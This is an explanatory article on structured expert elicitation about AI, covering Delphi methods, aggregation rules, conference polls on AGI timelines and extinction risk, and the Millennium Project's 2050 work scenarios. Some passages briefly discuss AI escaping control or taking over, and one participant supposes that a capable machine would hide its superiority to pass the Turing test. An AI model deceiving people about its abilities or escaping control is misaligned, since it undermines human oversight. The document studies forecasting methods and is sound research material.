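# Structured expert elicitation on AI capabilities, governance and catastrophic risk

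## What structured elicitation is and why it is used on AI

Structured expert elicitation collects expert judgments using a fixed protocol. The organisers decide who answers, what form the answers take, what respondents learn of one another's views, and how to combine the results. Since 2008 researchers have used it to ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, how governments and companies should govern it, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. AGI here means AI that equals or surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks, though the exercises define it differently. The simpler alternative is a one-shot survey, a questionnaire that people answer once without seeing anyone else's answers.

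Researchers turn to experts because there is little other evidence. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from a base rate, by dividing the number of past fires by the number of houses. There is no base rate for the arrival of AGI or for human extinction, because each can happen at most once. Records of smaller accidents with AI help only a little, since experts disagree precisely about the step from a faulty system to a global disaster. A government that writes a law on advanced AI, or a foundation that splits its money between AI safety and pandemic preparedness, still has to act on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody there has written it down.

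Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, made this argument for long-range planning in general. They wrote for RAND, a research organisation in California with close ties to the US military. Planners were already committing money to weapons, schools and cities ten to fifty years ahead. With no tested theory that reached so far, they were relying on intuition anyway, so they might as well gather it systematically from recognised experts. This is a reason to prefer a panel to a casual guess, but it doesn't show that the panel is accurate, and Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions they published were reliable.

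*The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, proposes judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine from avoidable uncertainty. This standard suits AI fairly well. If one expert answers 2040 and another answers 2090 because they read the question differently, their disagreement is avoidable. Better wording will not help if they chose those dates because they disagree about how far present methods can go.

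### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and may revise their answers over several rounds. RAND dates its early work on the method to the late 1950s and 1960s. In 1963 and 1964, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people for their study and got answers from 82, including the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and future weapons, and sent each four questionnaires about two months apart.

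The science panel's forecast for chemical control over heredity illustrates the steps. In the opening questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer asked for inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They reduced the replies to 49 items, including chemical control over heredity. Each expert then divided the probability of each item among a series of time intervals, and Gordon and Helmer used these probabilities to find the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance of happening. For control over heredity, the median year was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033.

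Gordon and Helmer then reported back to the panel that its members agreed that the breakthrough would come but disagreed about when. They narrowed the wording to the correction of hereditary defects and asked again, inviting people with outlying dates to explain why. The median moved to 2000 and the quartiles to 1989 and 2015. In the last questionnaire, they passed on the minority's argument that it would take longer because doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach, so someone would first have to learn to grow embryos outside the womb. After the experts read this and answered again, the median stayed at 2000 and the quartiles narrowed to 1990 and 2010.

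The range covered by the middle half of the panel's estimates had narrowed from 51 years to 20. For the median repeated question, the final interquartile range was five-eighths as wide as the original. Gordon and Helmer were cautious about concluding that the experts had learned from each other, because they had reworded questions between rounds and the panels' membership kept changing. On the automation panel, 42% of participants filled in only one questionnaire and 15% filled in all four. They left it to later research to compare social pressure with persuasive reasoning as causes of convergence, a question that also applies to Delphi results on AI today.

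The automation panel also forecast when a form of machine intelligence would arrive. The original item was about computing machines becoming the most significant source of intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer replaced it with an item about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. They later explained that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The panel's median forecast for the new item was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the final round, the median was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000.

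No such machine existed by 2000, although three-quarters of the panel had given it an even chance of existing by then or earlier. One miss is weak evidence against forecasts that gave only even chances. But the panel's estimates had converged without getting the date right, partly because a question about the world had been replaced with a much narrower one about a test.

In 1973 AI researchers applied the method to their own field. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, first listed hypothetical products that progress in AI might yield. They then ran a Delphi study in which AI experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when companies would sell it, and judged how possible and how desirable its applications were. Asking about products has an advantage over asking about levels of intelligence,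 because people can usually agree on whether a product is on sale. The four researchers thought machines were still far from the complexity of human thought. A year later they wrote for a wider audience of engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974), under the more confident title "Intelligent machines are on the way".

### Choices that shape the answer

The result of an elicitation may depend heavily on who is on the panel. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at the two general ones. This is unsurprising, since people who attend a conference on human-level AI tend to think it is coming. Questions about AI catastrophe also involve war, regulation and forecasting, and a machine learning specialist may have no special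 knowledge of these. Gordon and Helmer would have liked respondents to rate their own competence on each question, but saw that different people's ratings might not be comparable.

Question wording matters at least as much. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term that several surveys use instead of AGI, would arrive and when AI would outperform humans at all jobs. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the two questions were logically equivalent, yet the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all jobs within 120 years.

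Respondents can answer with a date, a rating or a probability distribution. A date alone is ambiguous, because one person may mean the most likely year and another the year by which they are nearly sure the event will have happened. Ratings, say from 1 to 5 for importance, are quick to give, but nobody knows whether one expert's 4 equals another's. A distribution provides more information but takes more work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and fitted a smooth curve to each person's three figures. They counted any forecast beyond 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the numerical analysis, which makes the combined forecast somewhat earlier than the panel's real opinion. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave at least one such answer.

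If experts can revise their answers, the organisers also choose whether to show them the median alone, the spread of answers, or the reasons as well. A dissenter who sees the median without reasons learns only that they are in the minority. Gordon and Helmer regretted not pressing harder for the minority's reasons, and thought an extra round would have been worth the trouble.

Finally, the organisers need a consensus threshold, a rule for how closely answers must agree, which they should ideally fix before they see any answers. If 72% of a panel endorses a statement, the panel has reached consensus under a 70% threshold but not under a 75% one. Gordon and Helmer judged that 10 of their 49 scientific items had reached a reasonable consensus, and used their discretion to choose 17 of the other 39 to pursue. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a study that reports consensus as its main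 finding needs a firmer rule.

### Turning many answers into one

An aggregation rule turns the individual answers into a single figure. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Their mean is 19.4% and their median is 10%.

A third rule is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the five answers become roughly 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.250 and 1.500. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives about 0.135. Odds of o convert back to a probability of o/(1 + o), which here is about 11.9%.

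All three numbers describe the same five people, and the largest is almost double the smallest. The rules also respond differently when one expert takes a more extreme view:

| The five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 19.4% | 10% | 11.9% |
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% | 25.4% | 10% | 16.2% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% | 19.0% | 10% | 4.5% |

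The mean is sensitive to high probabilities but barely changes if an expert answers one in ten thousand instead of 2%. That same change cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than half, and a single answer of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the others answer. The median does not move in either case, which helps if the extreme expert is careless but ignores useful information if that expert knows something.

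No rule for combining experts' estimates is correct for every purpose. The mean suits a reader who considers each expert equally likely to be right and wants one probability to act on. The median describes the middle of the panel well. The geometric mean of odds suits people who think in ratios, for whom going from 0.1% to 1% is about as big a step as going from 1% to 10%. Readers have reason to distrust a headline figure published without the rule used to calculate it.

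The same problem arises with dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when a single broadly capable system could do 99% of the tasks humans are paid to do. The median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years, but the mean was 106.2 years because a few very distant dates raised it.

### Other ways to run a panel

A Real-Time Delphi has no rounds. Until a deadline, participants can return to an online form as often as they like to see the others' answers and edit their own. The Millennium Project, an international network for research on the future, has used this design to ask how to govern AGI. The design avoids long waits between rounds, such as the two-month waits in 1963. But people who answer early see little feedback unless they return, and those who never return have in effect answered a survey.

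Experts at a workshop talk face to face, so they usually give up anonymity. RAND developed the Delphi method in reaction to this kind of meeting, because Gordon and Helmer worried about the influence of oratory, prominent authorities and a visible majority. But two people in a room can discover within a minute that they mean different things by "control", which might take a Delphi panel a whole round. A workshop often produces a set of scenarios or a map of where the participants disagree, and may not produce any numerical estimates.

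Experts can also supply the inputs to a model. In this procedure, called decomposition, the analyst splits a hard question into steps, asks experts about each one, and combines their answers. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, part of an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, lists decomposition among the known ways to improve predictive accuracy. Suppose experts give a 50% chance that developers build a certain kind of system, a 40% chance that it escapes control if they build it, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it escapes. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by this route. Each expert can then address only the step they know. But errors also multiply, so if each input is 1.5 times what it should be, the product is more than three times what it should be. And if the analyst has overlooked another route to catastrophe, the total will be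 too low even if the inputs are accurate.

In a deliberating forecasting team, members argue openly, often in writing and over weeks or months, and update their forecasts as they go. Some teams combine subject experts with superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate predictions rather than their knowledge of the subject. Unlike Delphi participants, who read a summary of other people's reasons, team members can reply to a colleague, ask for evidence, and try to change that person's mind.

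### Predictions, priorities and norms

Exercises that use the same method can have different aims. Some rank priorities, such as which of two dozen risks deserves attention first. Some try to agree on a norm, such as the reporting rules that panels write for medical AI. Others try to predict a fact, such as the year when AI will be able to do a given task, and only this kind of result can turn out to be accurate or inaccurate.

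Forecasts about a catastrophe by 2100 may take a long time to check. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, so testing their calibration takes many events, and a catastrophe by 2100 is one event at most. Researchers therefore also look at questions that can be settled sooner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues added four questions about the near future, including two on whether self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2019 and of 2021. A good record on such questions is some evidence of good judgment about 2100, but nobody can yet say how much.

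A forecast can also change the probability of the event it predicts. If experts announce a high risk, people may take precautions and lower it. One of Gordon and Helmer's panelists raised this kind of objection, and they answered it mathematically. Suppose f(x) is the probability of the event once forecasters have announced a probability of x. If warnings make people careful, f falls as x rises. For example, if f(x) = 0.30 − 0.5x, forecasters who announce 30% lower the true probability to 15% and are wrong, while those who announce 20% are right, because 0.30 − 0.10 is 0.20. As long as f has no jumps, there is always an announced probability that matches the true one. An honest forecast is therefore logically possible, though the forecaster has to guess how the public will react.

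No later event can show that a ranking or norm was correct, although another panel might repeat a ranking and a critic can examine the reasons given. A norm's authority also depends a good deal on who was on the panel. Murray Turoff devoted a chapter of *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* to the Policy Delphi, a variant for policy questions that aims to bring out the opposing positions on an issue and does not need the panel to agree.

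Mixing the aims in one questionnaire is risky. Gordon and Helmer asked their automation panel to rate ten remedies for unemployment by how effective they would be, how desirable they were and how likely governments were to adopt them. The three ratings were highly correlated. Governments may tend to adopt desirable and effective measures, but it is at least as likely that the experts' hopes influenced their forecasts. The same could easily happen when a panel on AI rates both the importance and the feasibility of a policy.

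The table lists the main exercises, with the early studies and several one-shot surveys for comparison.

| Year | Organisers | Panel | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | Gordon and Helmer | 82 experts on six panels | Delphi, four rounds | Dates of advances in science, automation, space and weapons; population; risk of war |
| 1972 | Donald Michie | Participants in a London lecture series | One-shot poll | Date of human-level machine intelligence |
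| 1973 | Firschein and colleagues | AI experts | Delphi | Dates and desirability of AI products |
| 2008 | Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom | Attendees of a conference on catastrophic risks | One-shot poll | Chance of human extinction and other disasters by 2100 |
| 2009 | Seth Baum and colleagues | 21 attendees of a conference on AGI | Survey with follow-up questions | Date and impact of human-level AI |
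| 2012 | Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom | 170 respondents from AI and AGI groups | One-shot survey | Date of HLMI and of superintelligence |
| 2016 | Katja Grace and colleagues | 352 authors of machine-learning papers | One-shot survey | Date of HLMI and of the automation of all jobs |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 attendees of three AI conferences | One-shot survey | Dates at which AI can do 50%, 90% and 99% of paid human tasks |
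| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | 169 superforecasters and subject experts | Deliberating teams | Chance of catastrophe and extinction, from AI and other causes |
| 2024 | Millennium Project | International panel | Real-Time Delphi | How to govern AGI |
| 2025 | Delphi study on AI risks | 272 experts | Delphi | Assessment of 24 AI risks |

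## Polls at conferences on AGI and human extinction, 2008–2013

Four polls between 2008 and 2013 produced many of the early estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it might be. In three of them, the organisers questioned only people attending a conference on the subject. The fourth also included two groups of AI researchers, but conference attendees still gave most of the answers.

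### Two precursors

The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a 1972 poll on when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the respondents as a London lecture audience, but Michie described them as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, says on its page *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

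Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the results of Michie's survey as 1% for 10 years, 17% for 20 years, 19% for 50 years and 25% for more than 50. These figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarks that almost three-quarters of the forecasts had not yet failed. This fits that reading, since the 44 people who chose 50 years or more are 71% of 62. The 50-year forecasts came due in 2022 and also failed. Michie's respondents also considered the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

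In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College, AI@50, marked half a century of AI research. Participants voted with wireless devices on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 were for "more than 50 years" and 50 for "never". AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's concerns that many voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. A year later the entrepreneur Bruce Klein ran an online poll with different wording and a different group of respondents. It received 888 answers, most of them expecting AI to surpass human intelligence within fifty years.

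### Extinction risk at Oxford, 2008

Participants in the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, held in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008, gave their best guesses of the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
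|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

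AI was the only risk for which the median estimate was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. For a natural pandemic, the median for a billion deaths was a hundred times the median for extinction. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has yet built, had the same 5% median for extinction as AI.

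The overall figure of 19% is roughly consistent with the estimates for individual causes. If the eight causes were independent, their median extinction estimates would combine to about 16%, leaving about 3 percentage points for causes not on the list (though this counts some of the risk twice, because nuclear wars are also wars). The total could still be wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge something more probable when a questionnaire spells out the ways it could happen.

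Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, although some people may have left a box blank because they thought the chance was zero. Suppose 50 people returned the form and ten of them left the AI box blank for this reason. The true median would then lie between the 15th and 16th lowest of the 40 written answers, but the published one would lie between the 20th and 21st. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered, so readers cannot estimate the size of this effect from the report. They called the survey informal and advised taking it with a grain of salt.

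### Four milestones at AGI-09

The survey at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009, was more careful. Its organisers adapted their questionnaire from earlier expert elicitations. According to Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, they drew mainly on a study in which experts judged aerosol forcing, the effect of airborne particles on the earth's energy balance.

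Twenty-one people took part in the poll reported in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others led or carried out research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

The organisers asked when AI would pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to pass as a human; solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who is about nine years old; do Nobel-quality science; and become superhuman. For each milestone, participants gave a best guess and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident. The organisers then put follow-up questions to each person individually. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, list the medians for the first three milestones:

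| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third grade | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The figures in the 50% column are best guesses, though AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that one participant seems to have meant something else by "best guess".

Participants agreed that no other milestone would come after superhuman AI, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. One argued that a machine capable of Nobel-quality work would find the Turing test harder, because it would have to hide its superiority. Another suggested that advances in language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a child.

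The organisers also asked how an extra $100 billion a year in funding would change the dates, but because of a typo the questionnaire sometimes gave the figure as $1 billion. The answers moved by only a few years. Several participants thought lavish funding would slow research down by turning scholars into administrators, and Goertzel and colleagues believed them because they stood to gain from the money. However, expecting $1 billion to move the dates by a few years is a very different opinion from expecting the same of $100 billion, and the typo mixed the two together.

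Participants also estimated the chance of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of them put it above 60% in every case. Such outcomes include more than extinction, so these estimates can't be compared with the 5% from Oxford.

### Dates and a quiz show, 2011

On 16 January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled attendees at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

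The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. The middle half of the dates given for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two people's answers implied that HLMI was impossible. Many participants gave a lot of weight to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" consequences, so the answers reflected individual uncertainty more than a split between optimists and pessimists.

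Sandberg and Bostrom found that this group expected somewhat later dates than the one at AGI-09. Differences in definitions may explain part of the gap, because a machine could pass a Turing test long before it could replace a scientist.

The last question on the form was whether Watson, an IBM computer, would beat two human champions a month later at Jeopardy, a television quiz that depends on puns and general knowledge. Watson won the match. Respondents had given it a median probability of 64.5%, with individual answers ranging from 30% to 90%.

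This was a good question because it had a clear answer within weeks, but one event is very little evidence of who forecasts well. The win favours a forecaster who said 64.5% over one who said 50% by a ratio of 0.645 to 0.5, or about 1.3 to 1. A reader who began with no preference between them should now be only 56% confident that the first is the better forecaster. Even between the most and least confident answers, the ratio is only 3 to 1. Someone who can judge a quiz machine a month before the match may also be no better than others at judging what AI will do in 2050.

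### Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012–2013

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the last and largest of the polls. They approached two sets of conference participants and two sets of AI researchers, mostly through personal links to an online form, and reminded those who had not answered. They counted 170 replies out of 549, although a few people belonged to more than one group and were counted in each.

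They defined HLMI as a machine that can do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person, but later thought that they should have specified what they meant by "most". They tried to avoid familiar phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" because these might put some researchers off.

| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
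|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 top-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Across all respondents, the median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. These medians exclude people who answered "never", as 16.5% did for the 90% level. The mean date for a 50% chance was later, at 2081, because a few people chose dates centuries away.

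In the last question, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that HLMI would exist at some point. On average they gave 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", and 13% to "on balance bad". The 18% mean is not directly comparable with the 5% median at Oxford in 2008. The Oxford respondents were estimating the chance of extinction before 2100, without assuming that anyone would build such an AI. An existential catastrophe can also be something other than extinction, such as a permanent collapse.

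The 18% also depends on which groups answered. AGI conference attendees made up 42% of the replies and gave the worst outcome three times the probability that the top-cited authors did. Weighting each group equally would lower the average to 14%.

Respondents also picked the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, ahead of artificial neural networks with 39.6% and large-scale datasets with 35.5%. Since then, neural networks trained on very large datasets have produced most of the progress in AI. In the AGI group, 46% picked whole brain emulation, but none of the top-cited authors did.

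### Elicitation with little structure

All four exercises count as elicitation, because the organisers asked a chosen group fixed questions. But they were barely structured, because respondents did not get the feedback that a Delphi study provides and could not revise their answers.

Of these polls, the one at AGI-09 came closest to a formal protocol. Its organisers asked each person for several points on their probability distribution and then for explanations. But they did not share the explanations with the group, so the participant who thought the Turing test was harder than a Nobel Prize did not have to respond to one who thought the opposite. According to Müller and Bostrom, it was also the least private of the polls, because participants answered on paper and not anonymously.

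Self-selection is a more serious weakness. AI Impacts considers the AGI-09 participants "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. A later poll at AGI-11 has the same problem. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of more than 200 registrants replied by email, and that nearly half of those who replied expected AGI before 2030.

Müller and Bostrom added the two groups of researchers because they knew most of the field was not at such conferences. But 115 of their 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both men had organised or hosted. Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told them he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire".

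To check whether the survey had missed sceptics, the researchers randomly picked 28 non-respondents from two of the groups and pressed them by email to answer. Three did, and their views did not suggest that non-respondents generally expected later dates. However, the other 25 had now declined twice, and their opinions would have been the most useful for this check.

### Armstrong and Sotala's critique

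A better sample would not help much if nobody can predict when AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, argued that experts are likely to predict this badly. In research on expertise, experts do well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, learn quickly whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts. Predicting the arrival of AI is a unique task, and most people who attempt it get no feedback during their careers.

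They also distinguished grind, meaning large but familiar work, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to predict when someone will have a new idea, and AI may need several. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Because it had been open for so long, they thought a solution was probably not close.

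They used a database of predictions going back to 1950, including 95 of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. They also looked for the Maes-Garreau law, the supposed habit of predicting that AI will arrive near the end of one's own life, and did not find it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

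The most striking conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. Sotala (2016), under the same title, explained that he had coded the data in one way and the codes were then misunderstood. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

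The mistake does not affect the rest of the critique. The argument about feedback does not rely on data, and 34 of the 95 predictions fall in the 16-to-25-year band regardless of who counts as an expert. That share, just over a third, suggests that forecasters habitually choose this range but does not prove it.

The conference polls fit the habit only loosely. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 39 years away in 2011 and about 27 years away in 2012–2013. At AGI-09, the median date for the Turing test was 31 years away. The argument about feedback applies fully to these polls. Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasters could do better by decomposing the problem, building models, and making interim predictions that they could check. The four polls included only one interim prediction with a clear answer and a near date, the one about Watson.

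### Scoring the AGI-09 milestones in late 2026

Some of the forecasts for the AGI-09 milestones can now be checked, most directly those for the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges converse for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then decide which was the person. Judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time and GPT-4o, a baseline, 21% of the time. The study appeared in PNAS in May 2026. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that GPT-5 has also passed a version of the test.

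If this counts, AI passed in 2025, fifteen years before the panel's median date. The panel had put the chance at 10% by 2020 and 50% by 2040, which gives about 20% by 2025 if interpolated linearly. A pass by 2025 was therefore unlikely but plausible under the panel's forecast, and it does not show that the panel was badly calibrated.

It is less clear whether Jones and Bergen's result counts. Some participants had asked which Turing test the question meant, and the organisers told them to think of a one-hour version, because a chatbot might cheat its way through five minutes. One participant wrote in a blog post, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), that he had always assumed the judges would know enough about psychiatry and AI to expose a machine quickly. Jones and Bergen's result doesn't show whether a machine could pass either of these harder versions. In a broader comparison,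 *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including conversation. They found that the gap between humans and AI was narrowing, but did not claim that it had closed.

The third-grade milestone is easier to score. Current language models can pass a written exam for nine-year-olds, so AI reached that version of the milestone before the median date of 2030. The participant who expected language processing to be enough for the exam was right. But a third-grader can also tidy a classroom and make friends, and it is unclear whether such abilities count under the organisers' wording, which was solving problems as well as a third-grader does.

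Nobel-quality science is the hardest of the three milestones to score. Goertzel and colleagues described the milestone as work of Nobel quality, not an actual prize, which leaves open who judges the quality and how much human help a machine may have. Waiting for a prize would delay scoring, often by decades, because Nobel committees can take that long to honour a result.

The panel's median dates for the written exam and the short Turing test were too late, whereas critics had expected AGI enthusiasts to give dates that were too early. This is only weak evidence of the panel's quality, because both results depend on progress in the same technology and so are not fully independent. GPT-4.5 needed coaching to seem ordinary, much as one participant had predicted when he said that a machine would have to fake human quirks.

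The remaining answers cannot be scored yet, and some never will be. The superhuman milestone had no clear criterion. The funding question assumed that AGI research would receive $100 billion a year from 2009, which did not happen. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by 2022, and it did not. The median respondent's 50% date is still fourteen years away. The Oxford estimates of extinction run to 2100 and can be scored only if humanity survives.

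### How others used the figures

Müller and Bostrom told the people they invited that the results would go into Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. In its opening chapter, Bostrom used the combined dates to argue that HLMI had a fair chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but he thought the medians left too little probability for a late arrival.

Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions. They argued that people should study the effects of superintelligence before it was too late, because experts expected it within a few decades and thought it quite possibly bad for humanity. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) drew a similar conclusion from the AGI-09 poll, writing in *How long until human-level AI?* that the possibility of human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration.

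The polls support this argument fairly well. An idea deserves study if a good number of informed people believe it, and a biased sample is enough to show that they do. It is not enough to show what AI researchers in general believed, and it is even weaker evidence for any particular year. The agreement between the polls adds less than it might seem to, because the same people often took part. Müller and Bostrom noted a significant overlap between the participants of 2009 and 2011.

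Later writers often encountered the numbers in summary tables. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* tabulates polls from 1972 on and warns that several groups probably contain too many optimists. Such tables can introduce errors. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives 2040 as the top-cited authors' median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom's paper gives 2050 for that group and 2040 for all respondents combined.

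## The Millennium Project's scenarios of work and technology in 2050

The Millennium Project used most of the expert judgments it collected about AI as material for three stories about work in 2050, whereas the conference polls asked for dates and probabilities and published the answers as numbers. Theodore Gordon, co-author of the 1964 RAND study, and the futurist Jerome Glenn founded the Project, a think tank, in 1996. Erwin, in *Additional Reading*, counts 65 "Nodes" around the world. These are mostly national groups of people and institutions that choose participants, translate questionnaires and organise workshops.

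*Work/Technology 2050* (2019) presents the Millennium Project's scenarios. The Millennium Project defines a scenario as a story that links the present to 2050 through causes, effects and decisions. A point forecast, by contrast, gives a figure for a date, such as 20% unemployment in 2040.

Glenn and his colleagues began by reviewing more than thirty studies of the future of work. According to the Millennium Project (2019), these mostly covered one industry in one country, looked less than twenty years ahead and recommended little except better education. They did not distinguish narrow AI, which is built for single purposes, from AGI, and none mentioned synthetic biology, the design of new organisms.

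The gaps became questions for a Real-Time Delphi with over 300 people from more than 45 countries. Glenn then drafted the scenarios, and over 450 people reviewed them in three more Real-Time Delphis. Elsewhere, the same publication uses the figure of 450 for all four questionnaires, so it is unclear how many of the reviewers were new.

### What the first panel expected

*2050* is a separate analysis of the first Delphi by Cornelia Daheim, who runs the German Node, and Ole Wintermann of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They counted 298 experts, 70% of them from Europe or North America, with four men for every woman. The panel's mean estimates of world unemployment were 11% for 2020, 16% for 2030, 20% for 2040 and 24% for 2050. The actual rate at the time was about 6%.

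These figures depend on the wording of the question. The organisers asked what share of the world "could be unemployed" if social, political and economic systems stayed the same and technological acceleration, integration and globalisation continued. Some respondents may have given their best guess and others the worst case they thought plausible. The published figures are also means, and some respondents expected 50% or even "nearly total unemployment".

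Respondents with more forecasting experience expected mean unemployment of 27% in 2050, compared with 21% among those with less. People with more expertise in AI and technology also gave higher estimates, with a mean of 14% for 2020. Daheim and Wintermann concluded that the more respondents knew, the more unemployment they expected, though respondents rated their own expertise.

Just under 60% of the panel thought a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be absolutely necessary or very important by 2050. In the comments, others argued that it would slow growth and make poverty worse.

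In its summary, the Millennium Project writes that "a growing body" of AI experts believes half the world could be unemployed by 2050, under the same conditions as in the question. That is about twice the panel's mean.

### Three stories about 2050

Each scenario is about ten pages long and written as if by someone looking back from 2050. In all three, the world has a workforce of six billion and AGI appears in the 2030s.

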